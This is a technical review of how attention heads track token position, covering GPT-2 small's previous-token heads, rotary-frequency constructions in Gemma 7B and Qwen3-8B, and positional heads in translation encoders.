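L4H11 could find the previous token by comparing the original position vectors only if neighbouring positions had different vectors. Yedidia tested whether the head works this way by dividing the positions into groups of ten and replacing each position's vector with its group's average, so that positions 41 to 50, for example, had identical vectors at the input.

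Averaging changes each vector only slightly. In an earlier post, *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia showed that the position vectors form a smooth spiral, so the average of ten neighbours lies close to all ten. But averaging also removes all differences within a group, and a head would need those differences to tell the previous token from the one before it.

The attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 hardly changed, and the model's output stayed almost the same. One prompt contained a series of requests to repeat a string exactly, and the last string was "apple orange". The model gave more than 99% probability to "apple" or a variant of it as the first word, and when Yedidia swapped the two words, it switched to "orange". It still distinguished the order of the words even though the two usually had the same position vector. Performance began to break down only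 when the groups contained about 50 or 100 positions.

This is good evidence that the three heads do not need exact position vectors at the input. They may still use approximate position, because the averages distinguish position 45 from position 145. After a quick look at the patterns of all heads, Yedidia noted that two heads in the first layer, L0H4 and L0H7, did depend on the exact vectors. Heads in that layer have no earlier heads to rely on, so a precise positional pattern there has to come from the input vectors. L0H7 is one of the weak previous-token heads in Adler and colleagues' table, with a share of 19%.

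Later heads have another source of information about order. A head that spreads its attention evenly computes a running average of everything up to the current token, because the causal mask hides the rest. Suppose that, in one coordinate, the blurred position vectors are 0 for positions 1 to 10 and 1 for positions 11 to 20. Positions 11, 12 and 13 have the same vector at the input, but their running averages in that coordinate are $1/11 \approx 0.09$, $2/12 \approx 0.17$ and $3/13 \approx 0.23$.

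GPT-2 small does have heads of this kind. For a given attending token in the first layer, the attention score is a sum of one part that depends on the attended word $w_j$ and one that depends on its position $j$. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* uses this to separate the two:

$$e^{s_{ij}} = f_i(w_j)\, u_i(j), \qquad \text{positional pattern}_i(j) = \frac{u_i(j)}{\sum_{\ell \le i} u_i(\ell)}$$

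A head's positional pattern is the attention it would give if all the words were the same. *Positional kernels of attention heads* finds three shapes: a sharp focus on nearby tokens, a slow decline with distance, and even attention across the whole text. It also describes six heads in the first layer whose attention is broad and depends only weakly on the words.

Yedidia then tested whether L4H11 depends on the output of earlier heads. He restored the original position vectors and, in all heads in layers 0 to 3, set attention to the previous token to zero at every fifth position. This clearly disrupted L4H11's attention pattern, although its own weights and the input vectors were unchanged.

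L4H11 therefore depends on information that earlier heads carry from the previous token to the current one. The experiment doesn't show what that information is, because it blocks a connection in 48 heads at once. These include the broad averaging heads as well as the early previous-token heads, and blocking the connection also removes information about the previous word. Blocking attention to the token two places back instead would have been a useful control, but Yedidia doesn't report this control.

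### The position signal in later layers

To see what position looks like after the first few layers, Yedidia gave the model a text consisting of one word repeated 1,024 times. All differences between the residual streams must then come from position. He subtracted their average at each layer $\ell$:

$$\hat{p}^{(\ell)}_i = x^{(\ell)}_i - \frac{1}{1024} \sum_{r=1}^{1024} x^{(\ell)}_r$$

Before the first layer, this gives the original position vectors minus their average. At later layers, it gives a signal that barely depends on the chosen word.

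The signal at layer 2 is also a helix. Its three main directions lie within 8 to 10 degrees of those of the original vectors, so the two helices occupy nearly the same three-dimensional space. But they follow quite different curves within that space, so a later head tuned to the original vectors would get positions wrong.

When Yedidia averaged this later signal in groups of ten just before L2H2, the head lost its previous-token pattern. The same averaging at the input had almost no effect. The first two layers can therefore rebuild the information L2H2 uses from averaged input vectors, but they can't restore it when the averaging happens after them.

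Two 2026 studies also find that GPT-2 transforms position information before later layers use it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows that the model's attention sink depends on the first position vector after the first feed-forward layer has processed it, not on the raw vector. Adler and colleagues found that four heads in layer 1 (L1H2, L1H3, L1H8 and L1H10) and one in layer 2 (L2H7) write a second version of the current token's absolute position into the residual stream. This second version is about as large as the original position vectors or larger.

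Yedidia had attributed the later signal to early heads with roughly even attention, and Adler and colleagues' results only partly fit this. Of their five heads, L1H10 attends widely, while L1H2 attends mostly to nearby tokens, usually the previous one. The other three attend mainly to the BOS token. BOS contributes the same value vector each time, but its share of attention changes smoothly with the current position, so the heads' output does too.

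Two findings about where the signal lies appear to conflict, but they come from different measurements. Yedidia analysed the whole residual stream, which still contains the original vectors, and compared only its three largest directions. This analysis found the later signal in nearly the same space as the original vectors. Adler and colleagues isolated what each head adds, and found that only 0.2% to 18.8% of the variation in each head's positional output lies in the space of the original vectors.

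They also removed this second signal from the five heads' outputs, leaving the original vectors in place. This raised the model's loss by only 0.0117 nats, but that was more than ten times the 0.0011 increase from removing random directions instead. Removing the signal changed attention patterns most in layer 2, which contains L2H2.

It is uncertain whether L2H2 needs this particular signal. Adler and colleagues don't report which heads in layer 2 changed. The removal raised the loss on numbers most, by 0.028 nats, and slightly improved predictions of the later pieces of split words. A model whose previous-token heads had stopped working should be worse at continuing split words, so either those heads use other parts of the position signal, or enough of them kept working to compensate.

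### How the early heads single out the previous token

When position vectors lie on a smooth helix, it is hard to pick out one position by matching its vector. As a simplified example, put the vectors on a circle, $p_j = (\cos gj, \sin gj)$, with $g = 0.01$ radians per token. If the query at position $i$ is $p_{i-1}$, the score for position $j$ is $\cos(g(j-i+1))$. The previous token scores 1, and the tokens on either side score 0.99995. The words themselves also affect the components along the position directions, and these effects would easily outweigh such a small difference.

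Yedidia found that L2H2 uses a more robust method, in which its query points *along* the curve, toward later positions. In the example, the score becomes $\sin(g(j-i+1))$, which rises by about 0.01 with each token. The difference between neighbours is now 200 times as large, but the score no longer peaks at the previous token, because later tokens score higher than earlier ones nearby.

Two further steps turn this slope into attention to the previous token. The causal mask removes all tokens after the current one. The current token would then have the highest score, but L2H2 also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, so the previous token scores highest. The table shows this mechanism and L4H11's with invented scores for "The cat sat on the mat", where the attending token is "on".

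| | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early head: score from position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Early head: reduction for the current word | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Early head: total score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **Early head: weight after the mask** | 8% | 22% | 61% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| L4H11: total score | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **L4H11: weight after the mask** | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

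Without the reduction, "on" would give 64% of its attention to itself and 24% to "sat". With the reduction, "cat" still gets a fair amount of attention, because the slope separates neighbouring tokens only gradually. This matches the blurry pattern of the early heads, which attend most to the previous token but also to others near it.

Yedidia inferred this mechanism from the head's raw scores before masking. Later tokens score higher near the diagonal, and a dark line runs along the diagonal. Six early heads have this dark line: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7.

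This mechanism should fail when the same word occurs twice in a row, because the head lowers the scores of both copies. Replacing "sat" with another "on" in the table changes the early head's scores for the first four tokens to 0, 1, −1 and 0. "Cat", two places back, then gets 53% of the attention and the previous token only 7%. Yedidia saw L4H11 falter at a repeated token, and he attributes this to the failure of the early heads it relies on. Wang and colleagues' test would rarely reveal this error, because it uses random tokens, and the same token seldom occurs twice in a row.

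These heads have a positional pattern on most text, but how they produce it depends partly on the words. This could matter for attempts to simplify them. *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers* (Thornton, 2026) sorts GPT-2's heads into positional and content classes and proposes replacing suitable heads with a fixed convolution, which mixes each token's neighbours using the same weights at every position. A fixed convolution would not reproduce the early heads' error at repeated words.

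### L4H11 as an aggregator

L4H11's raw scores have a bright line just below the diagonal instead of a dark line on it. The head therefore raises the previous token's score directly, as in the last two rows of the table. It doesn't need the mask to remove later tokens or a lowered score to rule out the current one.

A head can easily raise the attention score of the *current* token, because the query and key come from the same residual stream and the head only has to match them. The previous token has a different residual stream, so L4H11 needs something that links the two. Yedidia concludes that the early previous-token heads provide this link and that L4H11 combines their blurry signals into a sharp one.

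He doesn't identify what the early heads write, but there is a plausible mechanism. When L2H2 attends from "on" to "sat", it copies information about "sat" into the residual stream at "on". L4H11 can then use this copy in its query to match the key of "sat". The early heads also copy a little of "cat", but the softmax in L4H11 turns a moderately higher score for "sat" into nearly all of the attention. A match on the word alone would also find another "sat" 30 tokens earlier, so the copy would have to include at least a rough position.

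Another averaging test supports this account. Yedidia averaged the later position signal in groups of ten just before L4H11, and the head's attention pattern changed very little, although the same operation had severely disrupted the early heads. L4H11 therefore doesn't need a precise position signal at its own layer. Since blocking attention in layers 0 to 3 did disrupt it, the head probably depends on links between neighbouring tokens that earlier heads have already made.

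*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* finds that L4H11 behaves almost identically in the full model and in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which contains L2H2 but none of the other five early heads with the dark line. This may be only weak evidence against the aggregator account, because Wang and colleagues replace the missing heads with their average output over sentences built from the same template. In such sentences the same position always has the same grammatical role, so the averages can preserve positional information even though they remove the names. A better test would replace the early heads' outputs with ones from unrelated positions and measure how much attention L4H11 still gives the previous token.

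### Changing "turtle" to "pirate"

Yedidia also tested what L4H11 does for the rest of the model. He again used a prompt with many requests to repeat a string, this time ending with "ninja turtle pirate". After repeating "ninja", the model gave "turtle" a 99% probability. An induction head can produce this answer once previous-token heads have linked "turtle" to the "ninja" before it.

He changed L4H11's attention so that it linked "ninja" to "pirate" instead of "turtle", and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%. General damage to the model would be unlikely to shift probability to the word that the altered link pointed to, so this test is more specific than removing the head, which can only show that performance gets worse.

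Without the doubling, however, the probabilities hardly changed. Yedidia suspects that later heads also use the output of the other previous-token heads, which still linked "ninja" to "turtle", and that L4H11's output had to be doubled to outweigh them. This would fit Xu's finding that removing any single previous-token head from a similar model made little difference. But later layers rarely or never received a doubled output in training, so the 65% is weak evidence of how much L4H11 contributes at its normal strength.

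This account is based on one small model, and most of the evidence is attention grids from a handful of prompts rather than averages over many texts. The averaging and blocking experiments are simple enough to repeat on thousands of texts, measuring the change in each head's previous-token score. The natural next step for the "turtle" test would be to redirect L4H11 and the six early heads together, with their outputs at normal strength.

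## Gemma 7B: a previous-token head built from rotary frequencies

Gemma 7B is an open language model that Google released in 2024. It uses RoPE, so it has no position vectors like the ones GPT-2's early layers rewrite for later heads. One of its previous-token heads is in the first layer, where the residual stream contains only word embeddings, so the head can get token order only from the causal mask and the rotations of its own queries and keys. Barbero and colleagues found this head by measuring which rotary frequencies each head uses, and proved that rotations are enough to build its pattern.

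### Norms by frequency

Gemma's queries and keys have 256 coordinates each, which makes 128 pairs with 128 rotary frequencies. A rotation changes a vector's direction but not its length, so the contribution of pair $m$ to an attention score has a simple upper bound:

$$\left| q_i^{(m)\top} \rho\big((j-i)\,g_m\big)\, k_j^{(m)} \right| \le \big\|q_i^{(m)}\big\| \, \big\|k_j^{(m)}\big\|$$

If either norm is close to zero, the pair hardly affects where the head attends. Barbero and colleagues averaged these norms over ten Shakespeare quotes for each layer and for each of the 16 heads in the first layer.

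In every layer, most of the norm is in the low frequencies. The high-frequency pairs have small norms nearly everywhere except in the first and last layers. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, don't have this imbalance, so the rotations probably cause it. The query norms have much the same profile on Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic.

In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 stand out at the high frequencies. Their attention grids show purely positional patterns, with head 5 attending to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. A head in the last layer that attends to the current token also relies mostly on the fastest-rotating pairs. A norm profile can therefore be used to find likely positional heads before anyone looks at their attention grids. Barbero and colleagues call the method remarkably consistent, but they don't report how many heads they checked or how often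 it failed.

The large norms at low frequencies are weak evidence that those pairs determine where heads attend. Two long vectors at right angles contribute nothing to the score. A slow pair can also add almost the same amount to every score in a row, and the softmax cancels any constant. At middle frequencies the norms are small but not zero, and Barbero and colleagues accept that these pairs may still play a role.

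### A key one step ahead of the query

The construction starts with a single pair of coordinates and one frequency $g$. Let every query be the same vector $\psi$, whatever the word, and let every key be that vector turned by one step, $\rho(g)\psi$. After RoPE's own rotations, the query at position $i$ is at an angle of $ig$ from $\psi$ and the key at position $j$ at $(j+1)g$. The score depends on the angle between the two:

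$$s_{ij} = \psi^\top \rho\big((j-i)g\big)\,\rho(g)\,\psi = \|\psi\|^2 \cos\big((j-i+1)\,g\big)$$

At the previous token, $j = i-1$, the angle is zero and the score reaches its maximum, $\|\psi\|^2$. The extra step in the key cancels the query's one-step lead. Without that extra step, the head would attend to the current token, as head 5 does.

Another token could tie with the previous one only if $(j-i+1)g$ were a whole number of turns. With $g = 1$, that would make a whole number equal to a multiple of $2\pi$, which is impossible because $\pi$ is irrational. RoPE's other frequencies also rule out exact ties. The attention weight on the previous token is

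$$a_{i,i-1} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \le i,\; j \ne i-1} \exp\!\Big(-\|\psi\|^2\big[1 - \cos((j-i+1)g)\big]\Big)}$$

Every bracket is positive, so each term in the sum shrinks towards zero as $\|\psi\|$ grows. For any fixed text length, a large enough norm brings the weight as close to one as desired. Barbero and colleagues also prove that a single NoPE head cannot do this.

### Eight tokens, one and two frequencies

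This example uses $g = 1$, a squared norm of 10 and a text of eight tokens, and leaves out the usual scaling. The table shows the eighth token's attention distribution, first with this one pair and then with a second pair of the same norm, which has Gemma's next frequency, $10000^{-2/256} \approx 0.93$.

| Offset from the eighth token | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
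| Score, one frequency | 9.6 | 2.8 | −6.5 | −9.9 | −4.2 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| **Weight, one frequency** | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 59% | 1% |
| Score, two frequencies | 17.3 | 2.2 | −14.9 | −19.3 | −7.0 | 11.4 | 20.0 | 11.4 |
| **Weight, two frequencies** | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% | 0% |

With one frequency, the previous token gets only 59% of the attention. The key of the token seven places back is rotated six radians from the previous token's key, which is almost a full turn, so it nearly lines up with the query again. The seventh token in the text has no token that far back, so 98% of its attention goes to the previous token.

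The second pair turns a little more slowly. After six steps it has turned 5.58 radians, 0.70 short of a full turn, so its score is 7.6 instead of 10. Both pairs reach their full score only at the previous token. Part of the improvement comes from the larger total norm, but doubling the squared norm of the single pair would raise the weight only to 69%.

Longer texts make the difference much larger. After 44 steps, the first pair is within 0.02 radians of seven full turns, so a head using only this pair would need a squared norm of nearly 30,000 to keep 99% of its attention on the previous token, compared with about 115 in the eight-token text. The second pair points almost the opposite way by then, so the two contributions cancel. In the last-layer head that attends to the current token, no pair has a norm above 10. After division by $\sqrt{256} = 16$, a single pair can add only about 6 to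 a score, which is far too little for it to work alone.

### Ghost lines in Qwen3-8B

Near-matches like the one at offset seven also appear in a trained model, Qwen3-8B. In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) averaged its attention grids over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from a collection of books. Head 20 in the first layer is a previous-token head, but a considerable part of its attention goes to tokens at larger offsets. This attention appears in the grid as fainter parallel lines, which they call "ghost" sub-diagonals.

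Du and colleagues prove that some ghosts are unavoidable. If all queries are identical and all keys are identical, then for any set of rotary frequencies there are infinitely many offsets whose scores come arbitrarily close to the maximum. This is compatible with the proof by Barbero and colleagues, which fixes the length of the text and lets the norm grow, whereas Du and colleagues fix the vectors and let the text grow. A head can therefore be sharp up to some length and still lose its focus in a longer text.

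To remove the ghosts, Du and colleagues set each pair's contribution to zero beyond its first full turn. In the example with one frequency, the first turn ends after 6.3 tokens, so this would remove the match at offset seven and raise the previous token's weight from 59% to 98%. In Qwen3-8B, the change cleared the ghost lines from the head's grid.

When applied to every head without retraining, it also raised Qwen3-8B's score on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, from 35.7 to 40.0. Three other models improved by about one point or less, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.2 to 35.2. These results don't measure how much the ghosts had harmed previous-token heads, because the change also steadies other heads' attention scores for distant words.

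### Any offset, and the belief in decay

Turning the keys by $r$ steps instead of one moves the peak to offset $r$. With all pairs included,

$$k^{(m)} = \rho(r g_m)\,\psi^{(m)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_{ij} = \sum_m \big\|\psi^{(m)}\big\|^2 \cos\big((j-i+r)\,g_m\big)$$

Every cosine equals one at $j = i-r$. Attending to the current token, the previous token or the token 500 places back requires only a different fixed rotation between query and key.

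This formula helps explain the decay with distance that Su and colleagues claimed for RoPE. They get the decay from constant vectors, which correspond to $r = 0$ with equal norms in every pair. The score then tends to fall as the tokens move apart, because the pairs start in phase and gradually go out of phase. With $r = 500$, the same curve peaks 500 tokens back, so attention tends to increase with distance up to that point.

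Even when the query and key vectors stay constant across positions, the score decays with distance only if the two are aligned at the start. Otherwise, a rotation can bring them closer together. Barbero and colleagues drew one random query and one random key, repeated them at every position, and found no clear decline with distance. Independent random vectors show no decay because rotating a Gaussian vector leaves its distribution unchanged, so the expected score is zero at every distance.

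This is evidence against the idea that RoPE automatically makes attention decay with distance, but it doesn't show that trained heads treat near and distant tokens alike. Gemma's previous-token head tells us little about that, because its attention peaks only one token back.

Heads with much larger offsets would be better evidence. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found heads in Qwen2.5-7B with peaks at offsets above 500. These peaks appear as diagonal lines in the attention map, but the average attention weight on them is only about 0.001, a few times what uniform attention would give in the 6,000-token texts they used. Some of the lines may also be ghosts, as Du and colleagues suggest for lines of this kind.

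The disagreement affects how to explain the common choice to raise the base in the frequency formula. Llama 3 raises it from 10,000 to 500,000, which slows most of the rotations. The usual justification is that attention then decays more slowly with distance. Barbero and colleagues argue instead that slower pairs let heads match words by content over longer distances before the rotation spoils the match. In support, they report a small improvement from training models with the slowest rotations removed.

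### How closely Gemma follows the construction

The construction predicts that the query and the previous token's key point in the same direction after rotation, so that the score equals the product of their norms. Barbero and colleagues compared the two quantities for the first seven tokens after BOS. For head 8, the previous-token head, they report:

| Token after BOS | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
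|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from the norms | 76.5 | 79.1 | 102.4 | 61.3 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Score for the previous token | 31.0 | 35.3 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 13.7 |
| Score for the current token | 3.3 | 5.2 | −1.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The previous token's score is between 18% and 45% of the bound. Two random vectors with 256 coordinates would typically reach about 6%, so the alignment is real but far from complete. Head 5 fits the theory much better. From the second token after BOS onwards, its score for the current token is between 70% and 81% of the bound.

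Barbero and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra rotation that a previous-token head must learn. This isn't obviously right, since $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are separate matrices that training has to align with or without the extra rotation. The comparison may also be slightly off. They seem to have computed the bound from each token's own key instead of its predecessor's, because the bound has a value even for BOS, which has no previous token.

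The head can produce a sharp pattern without a perfect match. Even at the seventh token, where the gap is smallest, the previous token scores 10.6 higher than the current one, so it gets about 40,000 times as much attention after the softmax.

They repeated the norm analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, which uses the larger base and was trained on much longer texts. Low frequencies again dominate, and the large norms begin at a similar rotation speed in both models, a few ten-thousandths of a radian per token. They show the query norms of four heads in the last layer. One uses the high frequencies far more than the other three and attends to the current token. The replication therefore supports using norms to find positional heads, but it contains no second example of the previous-token construction.

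The small code model Phi-1 comes closer to providing one. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, averaged the queries and keys of each head and measured the angle between the two averages, pair by pair. In Phi-1's fastest pair, the angle is about 1 radian for the heads with the largest norms. That pair turns 1 radian per token, so the average key in these heads is about one step ahead of the average query, as the construction requires. Jonasson also thinks this is how the model selects the previous token.

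### Why different words have the same query

The construction assumes identical queries and identical keys, but Gemma's first layer receives a different embedding for every word. Cheng and colleagues searched Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B for heads that give, on average, at least 10% of their attention to one fixed offset. Using 500 long prompts, they found such heads at offsets from zero to four. Most of these heads kept at least half of that attention when the input was random tokens.

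In these heads, queries and keys vary little from token to token before RoPE rotates them. Cheng and colleagues stacked all the queries from a text into a matrix and measured the share of its total squared size that lies along a single direction, then did the same for the keys. In each model, the average share across positional heads was above 90% for the queries, the keys or both. Other heads had lower shares.

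If all the keys are the same, each token's attention depends only on offset, although tokens with different queries may favour different offsets. If only the queries are the same, the word at the attended position can still change the score.

Cheng and colleagues explain the near-constant vectors in the first layer of Gemma and Llama by the geometry of the word embeddings. The embeddings are very different from each other, but they all make roughly the same angle with a common axis, so they form a cone. In a positional head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ mostly keep the component along such an axis and shrink the rest. The result is nearly the same vector for every word, so the differences in score come from RoPE. The effect is strong in Gemma and more moderate in Llama. They attribute the constant part in Qwen2.5 to large bias vectors that the model adds to every query and key.

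Measuring each frequency's contribution to the actual attention scores showed that high and medium frequencies produced the peaks and low ones contributed little. This is better evidence than norms alone, because it takes the angles between queries and keys into account.

### The apostrophe head

Another head in Gemma 7B depends on both position and content. "I'm" is split into three tokens, "I", an apostrophe and "m", and the head attends from "m" to the apostrophe. When the previous token isn't an apostrophe, the head attends to BOS.

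The head's raw attention score is about 2 for BOS, about 7 for an apostrophe in the previous position, and below zero for all other tokens, sometimes as low as −12. The difference of 5 gives the apostrophe about 150 times as much attention as BOS. An apostrophe further back does not get this higher score.

Barbero and colleagues argue that this head detects a preceding apostrophe using the fastest-rotating pairs, which are visibly active in it. Because RoPE multiplies the effects of content and offset, a head whose keys have large norms in the fast pairs only for apostrophes will have a peak at offset one only when the previous token is an apostrophe. Large high-frequency norms therefore indicate that a head uses exact position, but its attention may still depend on the tokens' content.

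The default to BOS comes largely from one slow pair, number 119 of 128. In this pair, all tokens except BOS have nearly the same query as each other, and nearly the same key. The product of this query and key is about −85.5 before scaling, while the product of the same query and BOS's key is +24.9. Dividing by 16 gives −5.3 for ordinary tokens and +1.6 for BOS. The +1.6 accounts for most of BOS's score of about 2.

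This pair turns only 0.0002 radians per token, or about a quarter turn over Gemma's context of 8,000 tokens. Calculations from the vectors that Barbero and colleagues report show that the contribution of BOS stays positive over this whole distance, while that of ordinary tokens stays negative. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotary frequency cannot keep attending reliably to one chosen token as the text gets longer, because the rotation eventually reverses the signs.

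### Slow pairs that lower distant scores

Jonasson found that slow pairs with large norms often have a second function, which is to stop a head from attending to distant tokens. Let $\phi$ be the angle from a head's average query to its average key in one pair, measured in the direction of rotation. At offset $p$, the pair contributes

$$d(p) = \|\bar q\|\,\|\bar k\| \cos(\phi - p g)$$

Jonasson calls the pair a rotary offset feature if $d(p)$ stays below its starting value $d(0)$ at every offset up to the context length $P$. The pair must then turn less than once over the whole context, so $g < 2\pi/P$. The starting angle also has to be large enough. From a starting angle above $\pi$, the contribution falls until the query has turned by $\phi - \pi$, then rises and regains its starting value after a turn of $2(\phi - \pi)$. For this to happen only beyond the context,

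$$\phi > \pi + \frac{P g}{2}$$

The clearest example in Phi-1 is pair 12 (counting from zero), which rotates about a third of a turn over 2,048 tokens. Jonasson studied one head whose faster pairs give the highest scores to the current and previous tokens but partly realign further back, producing later peaks. Over the first 50 offsets, pair 12 lowers all scores by a similar amount, which the softmax cancels. At longer distances it lowers them further, so the head gives little attention to distant tokens it would otherwise attend to. A slow pair can therefore suppress distant peaks, but suppressing near-matches like the one at offset seven still requires several fast pairs.

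Gemma's apostrophe head seems to contain such a feature too. The angle in pair 119, calculated from the vectors for ordinary tokens, is about 4.06 radians, just above the bound of 3.96 for a context of 8,000 tokens. So the pair lowers the scores of distant ordinary tokens more than those of nearby ones. Attention in such a head does decline with distance, but the decline depends on an angle that the model learned.

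At the lowest of three cut-offs for a large norm, the frequency condition covers 97% of the keys with unusually large average norms in Phi-1, 95% in Llama 2 7B and 92% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The stricter condition on the angle covers 88%, 72% and 66%, respectively. That is still far more than expected by chance, since this condition allows only about a third of the possible angles in about 30% of the pairs.

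### Window width and the choice of frequency

Previous-token heads need high-frequency rotary pairs because their target is a single position. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how this changes with wider targets by training one-layer, one-head transformers to decide whether a marked token lay inside a window at a fixed distance from the end of the text. With a window one token wide, the head relied on high frequencies. As the window grew to 32, 128 and 512 tokens, the largest contributions moved to lower and lower frequencies.

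This follows from Fourier analysis, since a sum of waves can form a narrow peak only if some of them change quickly. A broad plateau needs waves that stay high over the whole window, and fast waves would put dips in it.

Standard RoPE gives every head the same frequencies, even though heads can use them very differently. In the toy task with a window of 32 tokens, the head mainly used one of its four rotary pairs. In Llama 3 8B, one head in layer 29 concentrates its attention on the equivalent of one or two tokens, however long the text is, and uses only a few pairs heavily. One head in the first layer spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens and uses its pairs more evenly. These are two selected examples, so they don't show how common either type is.

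AdaRoPE lets each head learn its own frequencies and a factor that sharpens or flattens its attention as the text gets longer. In one model, a head that already used high frequencies learned frequencies higher than those in standard RoPE. In four models trained from scratch, AdaRoPE raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 0.91 percentage points over RoPE.

Further runs with a 430-million-parameter model separate the effects of the two changes. The loss was 2.692 with RoPE and 2.663 with AdaRoPE. It was 2.685 when all heads shared one learned set of frequencies, which suggests that much of the gain depends on letting heads differ. But with separate frequencies and no sharpening factor, the loss was still 2.683, so neither change alone accounts for the improvement.

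## Telling positional heads from content heads: translation encoders, Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3

Gemma 7B's apostrophe head attends by both position and content, so it is not clearly a positional head or a content head. Researchers have labelled heads as positional since 2019, at first by counting where each head's largest attention weight fell. In a newer test, researchers move the words around and check whether the attention moves with them.

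### Positional heads in translation encoders

The term "positional head" goes back to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), which studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. Each model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The encoder has six layers of eight heads, and because it has no causal mask, its heads can also attend to later tokens.

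Voita and colleagues call a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative offset at least 90% of the time. In practice, that offset always pointed to the previous or the next token. The largest weight also averaged more than 0.8 in every positional head in these encoders, although the criterion doesn't require attention to be that concentrated. Other heads linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject, and one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

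To see which heads mattered, they multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. They kept the decoder frozen so it couldn't compensate for the removed heads. A model trained on film subtitles lost 0.25 BLEU (a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations) with only 4 of its 48 encoder heads left. A model trained on a more complex dataset needed 10 heads to stay within 0.15 BLEU of its original score.

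The subtitle model still had positional, syntactic and rare-word heads after pruning to 17 heads. When fewer heads remained, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations, so their original labels no longer fully described them.

Fixed-offset heads also appear outside translation models. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark and colleagues found them in BERT, an encoder trained to fill in blanked-out words.

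### Fixed patterns in place of learned ones

If many encoder heads attend only to a neighbouring token, a model may not need to learn their patterns. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, fixed the attention patterns of seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer before training. Three attended only to the current, previous or next token. The other four spread their attention over the wider left context, the wider right context or the whole sentence, with more weight towards one end. Training still determined what information these heads moved from the positions they attended to.

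The table gives BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers. The test sets differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Translation | Training sentences | Eight learned heads | Seven fixed, one learned | One learned head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | 32.91 |
| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 |
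| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 23.87 |
| German to English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 |
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 |
| Korean to English | 90,000 | 6.67 | 8.43 | 6.14 |

With millions of sentences, the fixed patterns lowered scores by at most 0.6 points. With small datasets they raised scores by up to 3 points, probably because a small dataset makes even simple patterns hard to learn. Models with a single learned head per layer did worse throughout, so the fixed heads did contribute.

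Raganato and colleagues also disabled one pattern at a time in the trained German-to-English model with 2.9 million sentences. Disabling the previous-token pattern lowered the score by 3.26 points and disabling the left-context pattern lowered it by 2.85, compared with 1.36 for the next token and 0.78 for the learned head. A model trained from the start with eight fixed heads scored 30.56, almost the same as the model with one learned head. The 0.78-point drop therefore reflects how much the trained model relied on that head, not how much translation requires it. All these models kept learned attention in the decoder, so the results don't show that fixed patterns could replace learned attention everywhere.

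### Where an offset average goes wrong

A head that matches nouns with adjectives can look positional. Voita and colleagues found that picking the word at one fixed offset from a noun identified its adjective in 72% of cases in one dataset and 80% in the other, while the best attention heads reached 74% and 81%. We can't tell from these figures whether the heads track adjectives or just attend to the neighbouring word.

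A 90% threshold would exclude a head that tracks only this relation, but the diagonal averages that Yedidia used for GPT-2 would not necessarily exclude it. Averages can also miss positional heads. A head that attends two places back from the token "2" and six places back from the token "6" selects its target purely by position, but no single diagonal stands out in its grid.

Random tokens remove the relations between words, but a head may behave differently on them than on an ordinary sentence.

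### A shuffle test

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, keep the words and change their order. Let $s(k, j)$ be the attention score that the last token, at position $n$, would give to word $k$ if that word stood at position $j$. The scores on the original text are then $s(j, j)$. The head acts positionally on this text if, for every reordering $\pi$ of the earlier tokens,

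$$s(\pi(j), j) = s(j, j) \quad \text{for all } j < n$$

and symbolically, meaning by content, if

$$s(j, \pi(j)) = s(j, j) \quad \text{for all } j < n$$

In the first case, replacing the word at a position doesn't change the score, so the attention pattern stays the same. In the second case, a word keeps its score when it moves, so the attention moves with it. Both definitions apply to one attending token in one text.

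A RoPE head acts positionally on any text in which all its keys are identical, which is close to what Cheng and colleagues found in fixed-offset heads. A NoPE head always acts symbolically because its score formula contains no position. By the same reasoning, GPT-2's previous-token heads would count as symbolic, because their position signal is part of the residual stream and the definition treats the whole residual stream as the "word". Rerunning the model on the reordered prompt avoids this problem because the model then computes a new position signal for each word.

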